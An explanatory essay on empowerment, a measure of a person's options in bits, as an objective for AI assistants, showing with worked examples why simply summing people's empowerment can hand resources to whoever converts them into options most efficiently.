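# Empowerment monsters: why adding up people's empowerment favours those with the most options

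## Empowerment, its sum over people, and the utility monster

Empowerment measures how much an agent could change its own future by acting. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and is measured in bits. An agent that can bring about any one of k distinguishable outcomes at will has log₂ k bits of empowerment. Researchers first used it as a goal for robots and simulated creatures that had no particular task. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed it as an objective for systems that serve people. Such a system would try to expand what people can do instead of working out what they want.

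A system that serves more than one person needs some way of combining their empowerment into a single score, and the simplest is to add it up. This invites an objection modelled on the utility monster, a well-known argument against utilitarianism. Maximising the sum would favour giving everyone else's resources to an "empowerment monster", a person who is unusually good at turning resources into options. No paper appears to set out the whole objection under that name, although there is literature on empowerment as a measure, on adding it up across people, and on the utility monster.

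### Counting futures in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The input is the agent's actions, and the output is what its sensors register some steps afterwards (later authors often use the state of the world itself). Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that the actions could carry into the output.

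Capacity builds on a simpler quantity, mutual information. Imagine an observer who cannot see what the agent does and sees only how things stand afterwards. Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that the outcome gives this observer about the action. One bit is what it takes to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. In symbols, with A for the action (or sequence of actions) and S for the later state,

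MI(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

where the sum runs over all actions a and states s, p(s|a) is the probability of s after a, and p(s) is the probability of s for someone who does not know the action.

As a measure of what a person could do, mutual information has a drawback: it depends on what she actually does. Someone who never touches a light switch sends no information through it, although nothing stops her. Capacity removes the dependence by taking the largest value that any pattern of choice p(a) could give:

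E = max over p(a) of MI(A; S)

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the pattern which achieves this maximum only serves to score the situation. It typically involves a lot of randomising, and nobody expects the person to behave that way.

Suppose a prisoner in a locked room can pace, shout or sit still. If the state we measure is which room of the building she will be in an hour from now, everything she can do leads to the same one, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has a hundred actions but perceives the same result from all of them, and so has no control. Now give the prisoner a lamp with a switch that always works. She can leave the lamp on or off, so she has two possible futures and log₂ 2 = 1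 bit. With ten lamps on independent switches, she can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of light and dark, which makes 10 bits. An eleventh lamp and switch would add another 1,024 patterns but only one bit, the same as the first, because empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of possible outcomes doubles.

An unreliable switch contributes less empowerment. If a lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity of its switch falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If it ends up in the wrong state half the time, the capacity is zero, because the outcome no longer depends on the choice.

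The 2005 paper simulates an agent on an endless grid. At each step the agent can move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. Nothing is random, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach: log₂ 5 (about 2.3 bits) for one step, log₂ 13 (3.7 bits) for two, and log₂ 61 (5.93 bits) for five. Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers a nearby agent's five-step empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box, it reaches no more cells than before, but it can also leave the box in different places. Its empowerment then rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or roughly 220 outcomes instead of 61. This gain disappears if the agent's sensor does not register the box. An agent's option space, the set of distinguishable outcomes it can bring about, therefore depends on the objects it can use as well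 as on its own body.

Definitions differ over what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues counted end states, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count trajectories, the full sequences of states, and let the agent react to what it sees along the way. On the open grid, two steps can lead to 13 cells through 25 different sequences of positions, so counting trajectories gives log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, while counting end states gives 3.7. The higher figure is the maximum for two steps with five actions, because empowerment over T steps cannot exceed T times the logarithm of the number of actions available at each step.

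### From one's own options to other people's

Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a general-purpose drive for the agent itself. Their examples included money, rank among chimpanzees, and board games, where a player with more available moves is better placed. They summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

The same measure becomes an objective for an assistant when one agent works to raise another's empowerment. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) cite a 2017 article by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani as a forerunner. Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics with empowerment.

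Empowerment is attractive as an aim because the assistant does not have to guess anyone's goals. In the main rival approach, an AI system infers what a person wants from their behaviour and then serves that. But people's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit many different goals, so the inference may go wrong. An assistant that unlocks the prisoner's door helps her whether she wants to go home, visit the library, or merely know that she could leave. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to maximise the influence of the human's actions on the future, without reasoning directly about the human's intentions.

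Cannell's 2022 forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* is an early and ambitious statement of the case. Cannell observes that people with very different values would still like more wealth, health and power, at least as options. Over a long enough horizon, people need much the same means for almost any goal, so an AI system that secures those means for them could do without a detailed model of human values. The "almost" is there because satisfying short-term wants, such as an expensive dinner, uses up options.

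Heitzig and Potham have since extended the idea from a single user to whole populations, first in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and then in the 2026 paper. They replace empowerment with their own measure and do not simply add it up. The objection is about the simple sum, so we discuss that first.

### The sum rule

The sum rule is the objective of maximising the unweighted total of individual empowerment:

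W = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

Here Eᵢ is the empowerment of person i in bits, and n is the number of people counted. Each bit adds the same amount to W, no matter who holds it. If one person has ten switches and another has one, the total is 11 bits. The total is also 11 bits if the first person has eleven switches and the second is locked in a room with no switches, so the two arrangements are equally good under the sum rule.

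*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests a sum of this kind in a simulation where an assistant shares a small grid with the user it serves and a bystander. An assistant trained to raise only the user's empowerment left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did in 106 of 110 layouts. Training it instead on the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the other 48%. The user collected less reward for reaching goals, and the bystander collected more.

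Summing over people therefore helped the bystander, whom the assistant would otherwise have ignored. But the user and the bystander had the same available moves, so the experiment did not test what a sum does when one person turns resources into options far better than another. Instead of empowerment itself, Yang and colleagues use a related measure they call effective empowerment, which is the mutual information without the maximum.

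They credit the sum to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but the "joint empowerment" in that paper is a different quantity. Van der Heiden and colleagues were training teams of artificial agents to coordinate and wanted an extra reward that would keep the agents responsive to one another without a separate calculation for every pair. They treated the whole team as a single sender, so joint empowerment is the capacity of one channel from all the agents' combined actions to the next state.

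The sum rule always adds up each person's separate empowerment, and this total equals their joint empowerment when people act in separate spheres. If two people have five switches each, and every switch works a different lamp, both figures are 10 bits. The figures differ when people act on the same thing. Suppose a staircase lamp has one person's switch at the top and another's at the bottom, and either switch flips it. Together the two people can leave the lamp on or off, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. Each person also has 1 bit if the other keeps still, which makes the sum 2 bits. If both flip their switches at random, neither person's choice changes the odds that the lamp ends up on, so the sum drops to 0 while the joint figure stays at 1. Joint empowerment also has no separate term for each person, so it doesn't show who holds the options.

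### Power as the ability to reach goals

The definition of empowerment doesn't mention goals. Heitzig and Potham regard this as a defect, since the ability to attain goals is arguably a large part of what people mean by power. Their alternative, capability-based power, starts from a list of possible goals, called a goal family. Each goal is a set of states of the world, and it is attained when the world is in one of those states. The AI system needs this list, but it doesn't need a belief about which of the goals a person really has.

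Each goal g gets a number C(g), the discounted probability that the person would attain g if she pursued it, given a model of how she and everyone else actually behave. C(g) is 1 for a goal already attained and 0 for one that is out of reach, and each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a goal that she is sure to reach in three steps has C = 0.9³, or about 0.73. Her individual power is then

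I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the goal family. Leaving delay aside, someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits, just as with empowerment. Ten reliable switches still make 10 bits if every pattern of lamps is a possible goal.

The exponent ζ (zeta) expresses a preference for reliable attainment. In the earlier of their two papers, Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes contribute 1 each, for a total of 2 and a power of 1 bit. The tosses put four outcomes within reach, each with a probability of one half, for a total of 4 × (½)^ζ. At ζ = 1 this total is also 2, so both choices would give the person equal power. At ζ = 2, the value they favour, the total is 1 and the person's power is 0 bits. They describe power as the logarithm of the effective number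 of goals that a person can attain.

Human error lowers capability-based power but not empowerment. Suppose the person with ten switches sets each one wrongly one time in ten. Her empowerment is still 10 bits, because the definition assumes the best possible use of the controls. But her chance of producing the pattern she wants is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so with ζ = 2 her capability-based power is just under 7 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that capability-based power is at least as large as empowerment for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, with ζ = 1 and every outcome a possible goal, but this isn't guaranteed for people who make mistakes.

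Even without mistakes, the two measures can rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with capability-based power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The set-up favoured agreement, because every outcome was itself a possible goal. An argument about one measure therefore needs checking before it is applied to the other. Heitzig and Potham also combine people's power differently, using an inequality-averse aggregate in which a bit counts for less the more power its holder already has.

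### Nozick's utility monster

The objection is modelled on a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. It takes up two sentences of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in "Constraints and Animals", a passage about what people may do to animals. In that passage, Nozick explores side constraints, which are limits on how anyone may treat a person, whatever the benefit to others. Utilitarianism has no such limits, because it judges acts by the total happiness and suffering they produce.

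Nozick asks the reader to consider utility monsters, beings that get "enormously greater gains in utility" from any sacrifice of other people than those people lose. Utilitarian theory then seems to require sacrificing everyone else "in the monster's maw", because this increases total utility. Nozick considers this plainly unacceptable. He adds that human beings might be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses. If so, he suggests, a morality that protected people absolutely and weighed animals by utility alone would put animals too far beneath people.

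Nozick specifies that the monster gains more from *any* sacrifice, so its advantage has to last however much it has already received. A creature that enjoyed only its first thousand apples more than other people do would take a larger share and then stop. The passage doesn't describe the creature or give any numbers. Later retellings add these details, such as an apple that gives an ordinary eater one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred.

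The empowerment version of a utility monster is a person who always gains more bits of empowerment from another unit of some resource than anyone else loses by giving it up. An AI system that maximised the sum of people's empowerment would keep moving the resource to that person until nobody else had any left.

In a footnote that mentions utility monsters, Heitzig and Potham observe that C, unlike utility, has a natural range from 0 to 1. This limits how much any single goal can add to a person's score, but only the size of the goal family limits how many goals one person can attain. An empowerment monster's advantage comes from having many options.

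## How a sum of bits decides who gets resources

The sum rule gives each unit of a resource to whoever would gain the most bits of empowerment from it, however many options that person already has. Suppose an AI system can lend out a technician for one hour. A factory owner has 1,000 bits and would gain 0.1 bits from the technician's help. A tenant has 3 bits and would gain 1 bit. Sending the technician to the tenant raises the total from 1,003 bits to 1,004, while sending her to the owner raises it only to 1,003.1, so the tenant gets the help.

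### Share of the total and conversion rate

A person's conversion rate is the number of bits they gain from one more unit of a resource. It depends on their tools, money and skills, among other things, and it may change as they receive more. If the AI system moves a small amount Δm of the resource from person j to person i, the total changes by

ΔW = (rᵢ − rⱼ) × Δm

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their conversion rates. The bits that the two people already have do not appear in this formula. A system that follows the sum rule therefore keeps moving resources towards whoever has the higher rate, and stops only when the rates meet or the other person has nothing left to give. The person who attracts the resources may be the richest or the poorest. Where poor people have the higher rates, as the tenant does, the sum rule favours them.

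A large share does matter when all of someone's options are at stake. Suppose that during a power shortage the AI system can supply either the factory or a block of 999 flats. The owner's 1,000 bits come from 1,000 independent switches in the factory, and each of the 999 residents has a single lamp to turn on or off. None of these switches does anything without electricity. Supplying the factory saves 1,000 bits and supplying the flats saves 999, so under the sum rule the system protects one person's switches and leaves 999 people with no choice at all. If the block had two more residents, the system would supply the flats instead.

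The formula still holds here if we treat the electricity supply as a resource that comes in one lump. The owner's conversion rate for that lump is 1,000 bits, because without it he has none. Food, rescue and urgent medical care often work the same way, since a person who dies loses every option. The same AI system could send the technician to the tenant but give the only dose of a life-saving drug to the owner.

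### Ten units and two people

The simplest case of an empowerment monster needs only a small difference in conversion rates. Suppose an AI system has ten units of a resource to divide between Ada and Ben, who both start with no empowerment. Ada gains 1.1 bits from every unit she receives, and Ben gains 1.0. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) If Ada gets x units and Ben gets the rest, the total is

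W = 1.1x + 1.0 × (10 − x) = 10 + 0.1x

The sum of their bits keeps rising until x reaches ten, so the sum rule gives everything to Ada, who ends up with 11 bits while Ben has 0.

An even split would have given Ada 5.5 bits and Ben 5, for a total of 10.5. The allocation with the highest total gives Ada 11 bits and Ben none, which raises the total by half a bit, or less than 5%. Ben goes from 32 possible futures to one, and Ada goes from about 45 to 2,048.

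Ada would get all ten units however small her advantage. At 1.001 bits per unit, giving her everything would raise the total by only 0.005 bits over an even split. If her rate fell to 0.999, Ben would get everything. An AI system has to estimate these rates, so a tiny error could decide who ends up with nothing. Even with a thousand people like Ben and ten thousand units to divide, Ada would still get everything, because each unit would add more to the total in her hands.

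If both people gain exactly 1.0 bit per unit of the resource, the total is 10 bits however the system divides the ten units, so the sum rule scores an even split the same as giving all ten to one person. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse aggregate would rank the even split higher.

The experiment with a user and a bystander involves a milder form of the same comparison. Yang and colleagues define a "local tradeoff action" as a step by the assistant that raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's, both measured against what a reference assistant would achieve. An assistant that maximises the plain sum has a reason to take such steps only when the user gains more than the bystander loses. This protects a bystander whose losses are large, but not someone in Ben's position, whose loss is always slightly smaller than the other person's gain.

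### What the logarithm does

Empowerment is the logarithm of a number of outcomes, so an extra option adds less for someone who already has many. Going from one option to two adds one bit, while going from a million to a million and one adds about 0.0000014 bits. Economists often use a logarithm in a similar way, to express that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. One might therefore expect the logarithm to limit the monster's advantage.

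The logarithm also makes large option sets count for much less than they would if the AI system simply added up everyone's options. Suppose the factory owner has a million options and the tenant has two. The tenant would contribute almost nothing to a sum of options. In bits, the owner has about 20 and the tenant has 1, so the tenant contributes nearly 5% of the total.

But the logarithm gives the same weight to every halving. The tenant loses one bit by going from two options to one, and the owner loses the same amount by going from two million to one million. The sum rule treats these losses as equal, even though the first leaves the tenant with no choice and the owner might not notice the second. If an AI system could raise the owner from 1 million options to 2.1 million by taking away the tenant's second option, the sum rule would require it to do so, because the owner would gain 1.07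 bits and the tenant would lose 1.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them, so for reliable options the sum rule picks the arrangement with the largest product of people's option counts. A person with no choice still has one possible future, so their factor is 1. The product therefore lacks the usual protection for people at the bottom, which comes from a single factor of zero making the whole product zero. For example, if one person has a million options and another has two, doubling the first person's options while reducing the second person's to one leaves the total unchanged.

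The total has no upper limit. It keeps rising as long as someone can keep doubling their options, which depends on how new options combine with the old ones.

### Options that add and options that multiply

Ten units of resources could be used in two ways. In the first, each unit adds one dish to a menu from which a person may order only one. Someone who starts with one dish and receives m units has 1 + m options, or log₂(1 + m) bits. The first unit adds a full bit, but the tenth adds only about 0.14. In the second, each unit provides a lamp with its own switch, like the prisoner's, so every unit adds a full bit.

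The returns in bits therefore diminish when new options merely extend a list. They stay constant when each purchase allows a further independent choice, which is the assumption behind Ada's and Ben's fixed rates. Heitzig and Potham remark that power could plausibly grow linearly with money if people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. If each assistant Ada hires makes one independent yes-or-no decision for her, and she can always hire another at the same wage, each hire adds one bit, despite the logarithm.

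Suppose Ada and Ben spend their units on menus instead of switches. Each unit gets Ada 1.1 dishes and Ben one, so she still has a 10% advantage. If Ada receives x of the ten units, her empowerment is log₂(1 + 1.1x) and Ben's is log₂(1 + 10 − x). The total is highest when Ada receives about 5.05 units and Ben receives 4.95, whereas with switches she received all ten with the same advantage.

In general, when returns diminish, the system should give each small amount to whoever currently has the highest conversion rate. As a person receives more, their rate falls, until someone else's is just as high. At the best division, everyone who receives anything has the same rate, and anyone who receives nothing would have a rate no higher than that even for their first unit. Information theorists use this condition to divide power among communication channels. Xie's lecture slides, *Parallel Gaussian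 Channels*, introduce it with a Christmas shopping list. A shopper with a fixed budget chooses among several kinds of gift at different prices, and the value of spending w on gifts that cost p each is log(1 + w/p). Ada's and Ben's menus follow the same formula, with a slightly smaller p for Ada.

Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Suppose m units of a resource are worth m²/10 bits to either of two equally able people. Splitting ten units evenly gives each person 2.5 bits, for a total of 5, while giving all ten to one person yields 10. The sum rule therefore gives everything to one of them, but it doesn't determine which. Returns may increase when parts are useful only in combination, or when an expensive machine is useless to a buyer who can't afford all of it.

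Under increasing returns, the person who already has more of the resource does tend to get more of it. If one of these two people has five units and the other four, the next unit is worth 1.1 bits to the first person and 0.9 to the second. Each unit the first person receives widens the gap. Someone with no special talent could become an empowerment monster just by starting slightly ahead.

### Water-filling between two people

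So far the options have been perfectly reliable. With unreliable ones, the standard example of diminishing returns is the Gaussian channel. Imagine that Ada and Ben each control a pointer on a separate dial. Each can push their own pointer left or right, but random jitter moves it as well, following a bell curve. With little power, a push disappears in the jitter. With more power, a person can move the pointer to several positions that an observer could reliably tell apart. If P is the average power of the pushes, g is the gain (how strongly a unit of power shows up on the dial) and the jitter has a variance of 1, the capacity is

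C = ½ log₂(1 + gP)

This is the person's empowerment in bits, with the dial as the outcome.

Researchers use the same formula to approximate empowerment in more complicated systems. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) start from what would happen if an agent did nothing. They treat its actions as small pushes away from this course and keep only the part of the response that is proportional to the push. They assume that the pushes follow a bell curve, and they add noise to the agent's sensor readings. This leaves a set of Gaussian channels, one for each independent direction in which the agent can influence its future. The calculation divides the agent's fixed power budget among these channels to maximize their total capacity.

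In that work every agent has its own budget. The sum rule applies the same mathematics to a single budget that an AI system divides among different people. Let Ada have a gain of 10 and Ben a gain of 1. The system chooses their amounts of power, P₁ and P₂, to maximise

½ log₂(1 + 10P₁) + ½ log₂(1 + P₂)

with P₁ + P₂ equal to the budget.

The solution has the name water-filling, and a textbook chapter, *Capacity of wireless channels*, derives it from the condition of equal conversion rates. (The chapter leaves out the factor of one half because its signals are complex numbers, which makes no difference to the division.) Picture a vessel with an uneven floor. Each channel has its own section of floor, whose height is the noise divided by the gain, so good channels have a low floor. The system pours the budget in like water. The water settles at one level everywhere, and its depth over each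 section is the power for that channel:

Pᵢ = (water level) − (noise ÷ gain), or zero if the floor is above the water

Ada's floor is at 1/10 = 0.1 and Ben's is at 1/1 = 1, so Ben gets nothing until the water level reaches 1, when Ada has 0.9 units. Her first small amount of power adds about 7.2 bits per unit, ten times the 0.72 that Ben's would add. Once she has 0.9 units, her rate has also fallen to 0.72, and they share any further power equally.

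| Budget | Ada's power | Ben's power | Ada's bits | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.16 | 0.50 |
| 8.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.82 | 1.16 |
| 98.9 | 49.9 | 49.0 | 4.48 | 2.82 |

With a budget of 8.9, the water level is 5, so Ada gets 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 units and Ben gets 5 − 1 = 4. Because returns diminish, Ada's tenfold initial advantage gets her only 0.9 units more than Ben. In the example with constant returns, an advantage of 10% was enough to leave him with nothing. The division therefore depends far more on the shape of the returns than on the size of the advantage.

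Ben's empowerment is still much lower than Ada's. She has 2.82 bits, or about seven distinguishable positions of the pointer, and he has 1.16 bits, or a little over two. Almost all of this gap comes from the difference in gain, not from the sum rule. If the system gave each of them 4.45 units, Ada would have 2.75 bits and Ben 1.22, almost the same as before. Once both of them are receiving power, the gap stays at ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.66 bits, however large the budget becomes. The sum rule equalises how much empowerment the next unit of power would add for each person, but not their total empowerment. To make their totals equal, the system would have to supply Ben with ten times as much power as Ada.

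Diminishing returns also fail to protect Ben when resources are scarce. As Xie puts it, "very noisy channels are abandoned." How large the budget must be before Ben receives anything depends on how weak he is and how many stronger people there are. If his gain were 0.01, his floor would be at 100 and he would get nothing until Ada had 99.9 units. If his gain were still 1 but there were 99 people with Ada's gain of 10, each of them would need to reach 0.9 units first, so he would get nothing unless the budget exceeded 89.1. Someone with a severe disadvantage could therefore receive nothing in a society that was fairly rich overall.

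### When everyone shares one channel

Water-filling gives weaker people a share because each person's returns diminish separately. Ada's dial fills up with distinguishable positions while Ben's is still empty. The result changes if they both act on the same dial.

Mobile phone networks face this problem in practice, as another chapter of the same textbook, *Multiuser capacity and opportunistic communication*, explains. When several phones transmit to one base station on the same frequency, the most they can send in total depends on the combined strength of their signals. With Ada's and Ben's gains and the same factor of one half, the formula is

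½ log₂(1 + 10P₁ + P₂)

The total is now a single logarithm of a sum that includes both users. A unit of power adds 10 to that sum if it goes to Ada and 1 if it goes to Ben, however much power Ada already has, because the logarithm diminishes the returns for both of them together. To maximise the total, the system must therefore give all the power to the strongest user at every budget. With 8.9 units, this yields 3.25 bits, compared with 2.82 for an even split. The chapter warns against assuming that the best policy is to water-fill over the users, because a second user does not add a second channel.

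In a real network, the user with the strongest signal changes from moment to moment, because signals fade and recover as people and objects move. If everyone's signal varies in the same way, each phone is sometimes the strongest, and always serving the strongest phone maximises each user's long-run throughput as well as the total. A temporary advantage in conversion rate can therefore be harmless even under this rule. But someone who lives next to the base station has a better signal nearly all the time, and the chapter calls it "highly unfair" when such a user gets all the system's resources.

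The designers of IS-856, a third-generation standard for mobile data, used a scheduler that serves the phone whose available data rate is highest relative to its own recent average. In the long run, this maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' throughputs, whereas the sum rule adds up the throughputs themselves, which are already in bits per second. Because the logarithm falls without limit as throughput approaches zero, no gain to the strongest user can make up for cutting someone off completely.

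## How actuators, wealth and compute enlarge an option space

The division depends mostly on the shape of the returns, so whether an empowerment monster could exist depends on how quickly empowerment, measured in bits, grows with the things people acquire, such as machines, money and computing power.

### Hands, switches and speed

A person who can set n independent switches has n bits. If she has only one free hand, a larger panel helps her much less. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a board of m switches on which a person can, at each step, flip one switch or leave the board alone. That makes m + 1 possible actions, each with a different result, so over T steps she has

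T × log₂(m + 1)

bits, counting the full sequence of patterns, which is the ceiling for that many actions. With seven switches and three steps, it comes to 3 × 3 = 9 bits. A board of fifteen switches would raise the figure to 12, but a second hand with its own board of seven would double it to 18. Bits therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of things within reach, and linearly with the number of things a person can move at the same time.

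Speed has the same effect as an extra hand. If she works twice as fast, she takes six steps in the time she previously took three and again has 18 bits. By this measure, a machine that acts a thousand times a second can match a thousand machines that each act once a second. A longer horizon also adds steps, so everyone has more bits when an AI system measures empowerment over a year instead of a day, and the gap between fast and slow people widens in proportion.

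Speed has constant returns only if the outcome includes the path taken as well as the end state. If only the final pattern of the seven lamps matters, three steps can produce 64 patterns, or 6 bits, and seven steps can produce all 128, or 7 bits, after which working faster adds no more options.

### Redundant controls, coarse sensors and energy

More controls don't always give a person more options. If she has two switches that work the same lamp, she can set them in four ways but produce only two outcomes, on or off, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

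Coarse sensors have a similar effect. A dimmer with 100 settings provides only 1 bit of empowerment if the sensor can only tell light from dark, 3.3 bits if it distinguishes ten levels, and 6.6 bits if it distinguishes all 100. Doubling the sensor's resolution adds at most 1 bit.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) notes that measured empowerment can become infinite when controls are continuous and noiseless. It recommends that researchers comparing two systems state the resolution and use the same one for both. A rule that adds up people's empowerment needs the same precaution. Otherwise a person would seem to have more options merely because the AI system recorded her surroundings in finer detail.

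Takahashi and Hayashi also relate empowerment to energy, using a curve that gives the most bits an agent can have when its actions use no more than a given number of joules on average. The slope of the curve is the agent's conversion rate from energy to bits. For a fixed set of actuators, the slope never increases as the energy limit rises, because an agent can always switch at random between a low-energy and a high-energy pattern of choice and get at least the average of their bits. Increasing returns must therefore come from a change in the actuators.

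Energy is unlikely to cap anyone's empowerment soon, because real actuators are far from the thermodynamic limit. Takahashi and Hayashi base this limit on the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which at room temperature corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

### Money and the limits of giving instructions

Money buys other people's work as well as machines and energy. Heitzig and Potham suggest that power may grow linearly with money, assuming that each hired person makes an independent choice in the payer's favour. But an employee's choice adds to the employer's empowerment only if it depends on something the employer does. If a painter decides alone whether a fence will be green or white, the employer's actions carry no information about the colour. If she can name the colour and the painter complies, she gains one bit of empowerment.

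The employer's gains from hiring are therefore limited by how many instructions she can give. As long as she has time to give every employee a separate yes-or-no instruction, each new employee adds a full bit. Once she has no time left, further hiring only gives her more people to choose between. Suppose that she can tell only one employee at a time to flip a switch. Like the person with one hand, she then gets log₂(m + 1) bits per instruction from m employees. Going from 7 employees to 1,023 multiplies her wage bill by about 146 but raises her bits per instruction only from 3 to 10.

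Having managers write the instructions for her does not remove this limit, because what they decide themselves does not depend on her actions. Money spent on hiring people increases empowerment linearly at first and logarithmically later.

Wealth can also be a stock of options for later. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to maximise its own empowerment, with no other reward, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. One part of the program steers the agent towards promising situations. Another part tries out different skills from there, and a classifier predicts from the results which skill the agent used. The more reliable its predictions, the more bits of empowerment the program assigns to the situation.

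The agent learned to gather wood and saplings, build a crafting table and make tools, and its estimated empowerment rose as it did so. It completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration methods. Ji and colleagues describe the agent as gaining empowerment while it gathers and spending it when it carries out a skill.

The experiment favoured gathering because Ji and colleagues defined outcomes by the agent's inventory. They don't report how many bits each additional resource added. Their results support the idea that resources increase empowerment, but don't show whether the returns are constant or diminishing.

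### One lamp, counted twice

Hiring can also make the sum count the same options twice. Suppose Clara employs Dan to operate a lamp, and he always does what she tells him. Dan can leave the lamp on or off, so he has 1 bit of empowerment. Clara can do the same by instructing him, so she also has 1 bit. The sum rule gives 2 bits, although there is only one lamp with two states.

Two people with switches for the same staircase lamp can cancel out each other's control, but Clara and Dan don't, because her empowerment is calculated on the assumption that he obeys her, while his is calculated from everything he is physically able to do. If Dan mishears one instruction in ten, Clara's empowerment falls to 0.53 bits and his stays at 1.

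The sum rule counts the same lamp again for each level of management. If an owner instructs a director, who instructs a manager, who instructs Dan, all four have 1 bit from that lamp. The total is the same as if four people had a lamp each.

An AI system that follows the rule would have a reason to place people under someone's command. Nine people with one lamp each have 9 bits between them. If a tenth person gains the ability to instruct them all, the total rises to 18 bits, because the sum counts the nine people's options a second time as hers and subtracts nothing from theirs. This gives her a very high conversion rate.

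The joint empowerment that van der Heiden and colleagues use doesn't have this problem. Clara and Dan's lamp counts for 1 bit in total, which is also the most either of them could have alone.

Capability-based power limits double counting in a different way. When Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's chance of attaining a goal, they average over everyone else's possible goals. They also use the same model of Dan's behaviour in his own score and in Clara's. Suppose Clara and Dan are each equally likely to want the lamp on or off, and Dan obeys Clara with probability q when they disagree. Clara gets her way with probability ½ + q/2, and Dan gets his with probability 1 − q/2. These probabilities always add up to 1.5, so Clara and Dan cannot both be certain to succeed. If Dan always obeys, Clara is certain to succeed and Dan has an even chance, just as he would without a switch.

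### What compute adds if everyone already plays perfectly

Better thinking does not directly raise channel capacity, because channel capacity already assumes the best possible use of the controls. Someone who doesn't know the six-digit code to a locked safe can still press the right keys, so her empowerment already includes the option of opening it. A computer that works out the code leaves her empowerment unchanged but raises her capability-based power, since her chance of opening the safe on the first attempt goes from one in a million to near certainty.

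Takahashi and Hayashi treat empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its surroundings, not of the program controlling the body. Compute can still raise empowerment by improving that connection. A faster processor lets a machine complete more steps within the time horizon. Its empowerment in bits then rises in proportion to processor speed until something else, such as a motor, becomes the limit.

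Compute can also improve sensing. Suppose someone reverses the wiring of a lamp at random every morning. A person who doesn't know which way it is wired can't choose between light and darkness, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. A program that recognises the wiring from a camera image gives her 1 bit. Once the program does this reliably, more compute doesn't increase her empowerment.

If an empowerment score depends on what a person believes, learning can raise it even when her actual control stays the same. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment from subjective empowerment, which depends on an agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions. Suppose all three doors of a room open, but a visitor believes one is stuck. Her subjective empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After she tries that door, it rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, although the room has not changed.

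### Better decisions and longer menus

Capability-based power rewards better decisions as well as better controls. Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences for a menu of k options, each of which leads to a different outcome that the person might want. They assume that she picks the option she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β (beta) represents the quality of her decisions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases she approaches certainty. With β = 3, she picks correctly from two options 95% of the time and from nineteen options 53% of the time. Her power is

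I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ]

where ζ is the preference for reliable attainment. A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second, because she makes more mistakes. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best menu size:

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

At ζ = 2, some menus compare as follows.

| Options on the menu | Empowerment | Power at β = 3 | Power at β = 6 |
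|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 4.12 |
| 402 | 8.65 | −0.13 | 6.66 |

The best menu has about 19 options for the person with β = 3 and about 402 for the person with β = 6. Doubling β raises the power a person gets from her best menu from 2.4 to 6.7 bits. An AI system that maximised empowerment would ignore this difference and show both people as many options as it could. The person with β = 3 would be slightly worse off with 402 options than with no choice.

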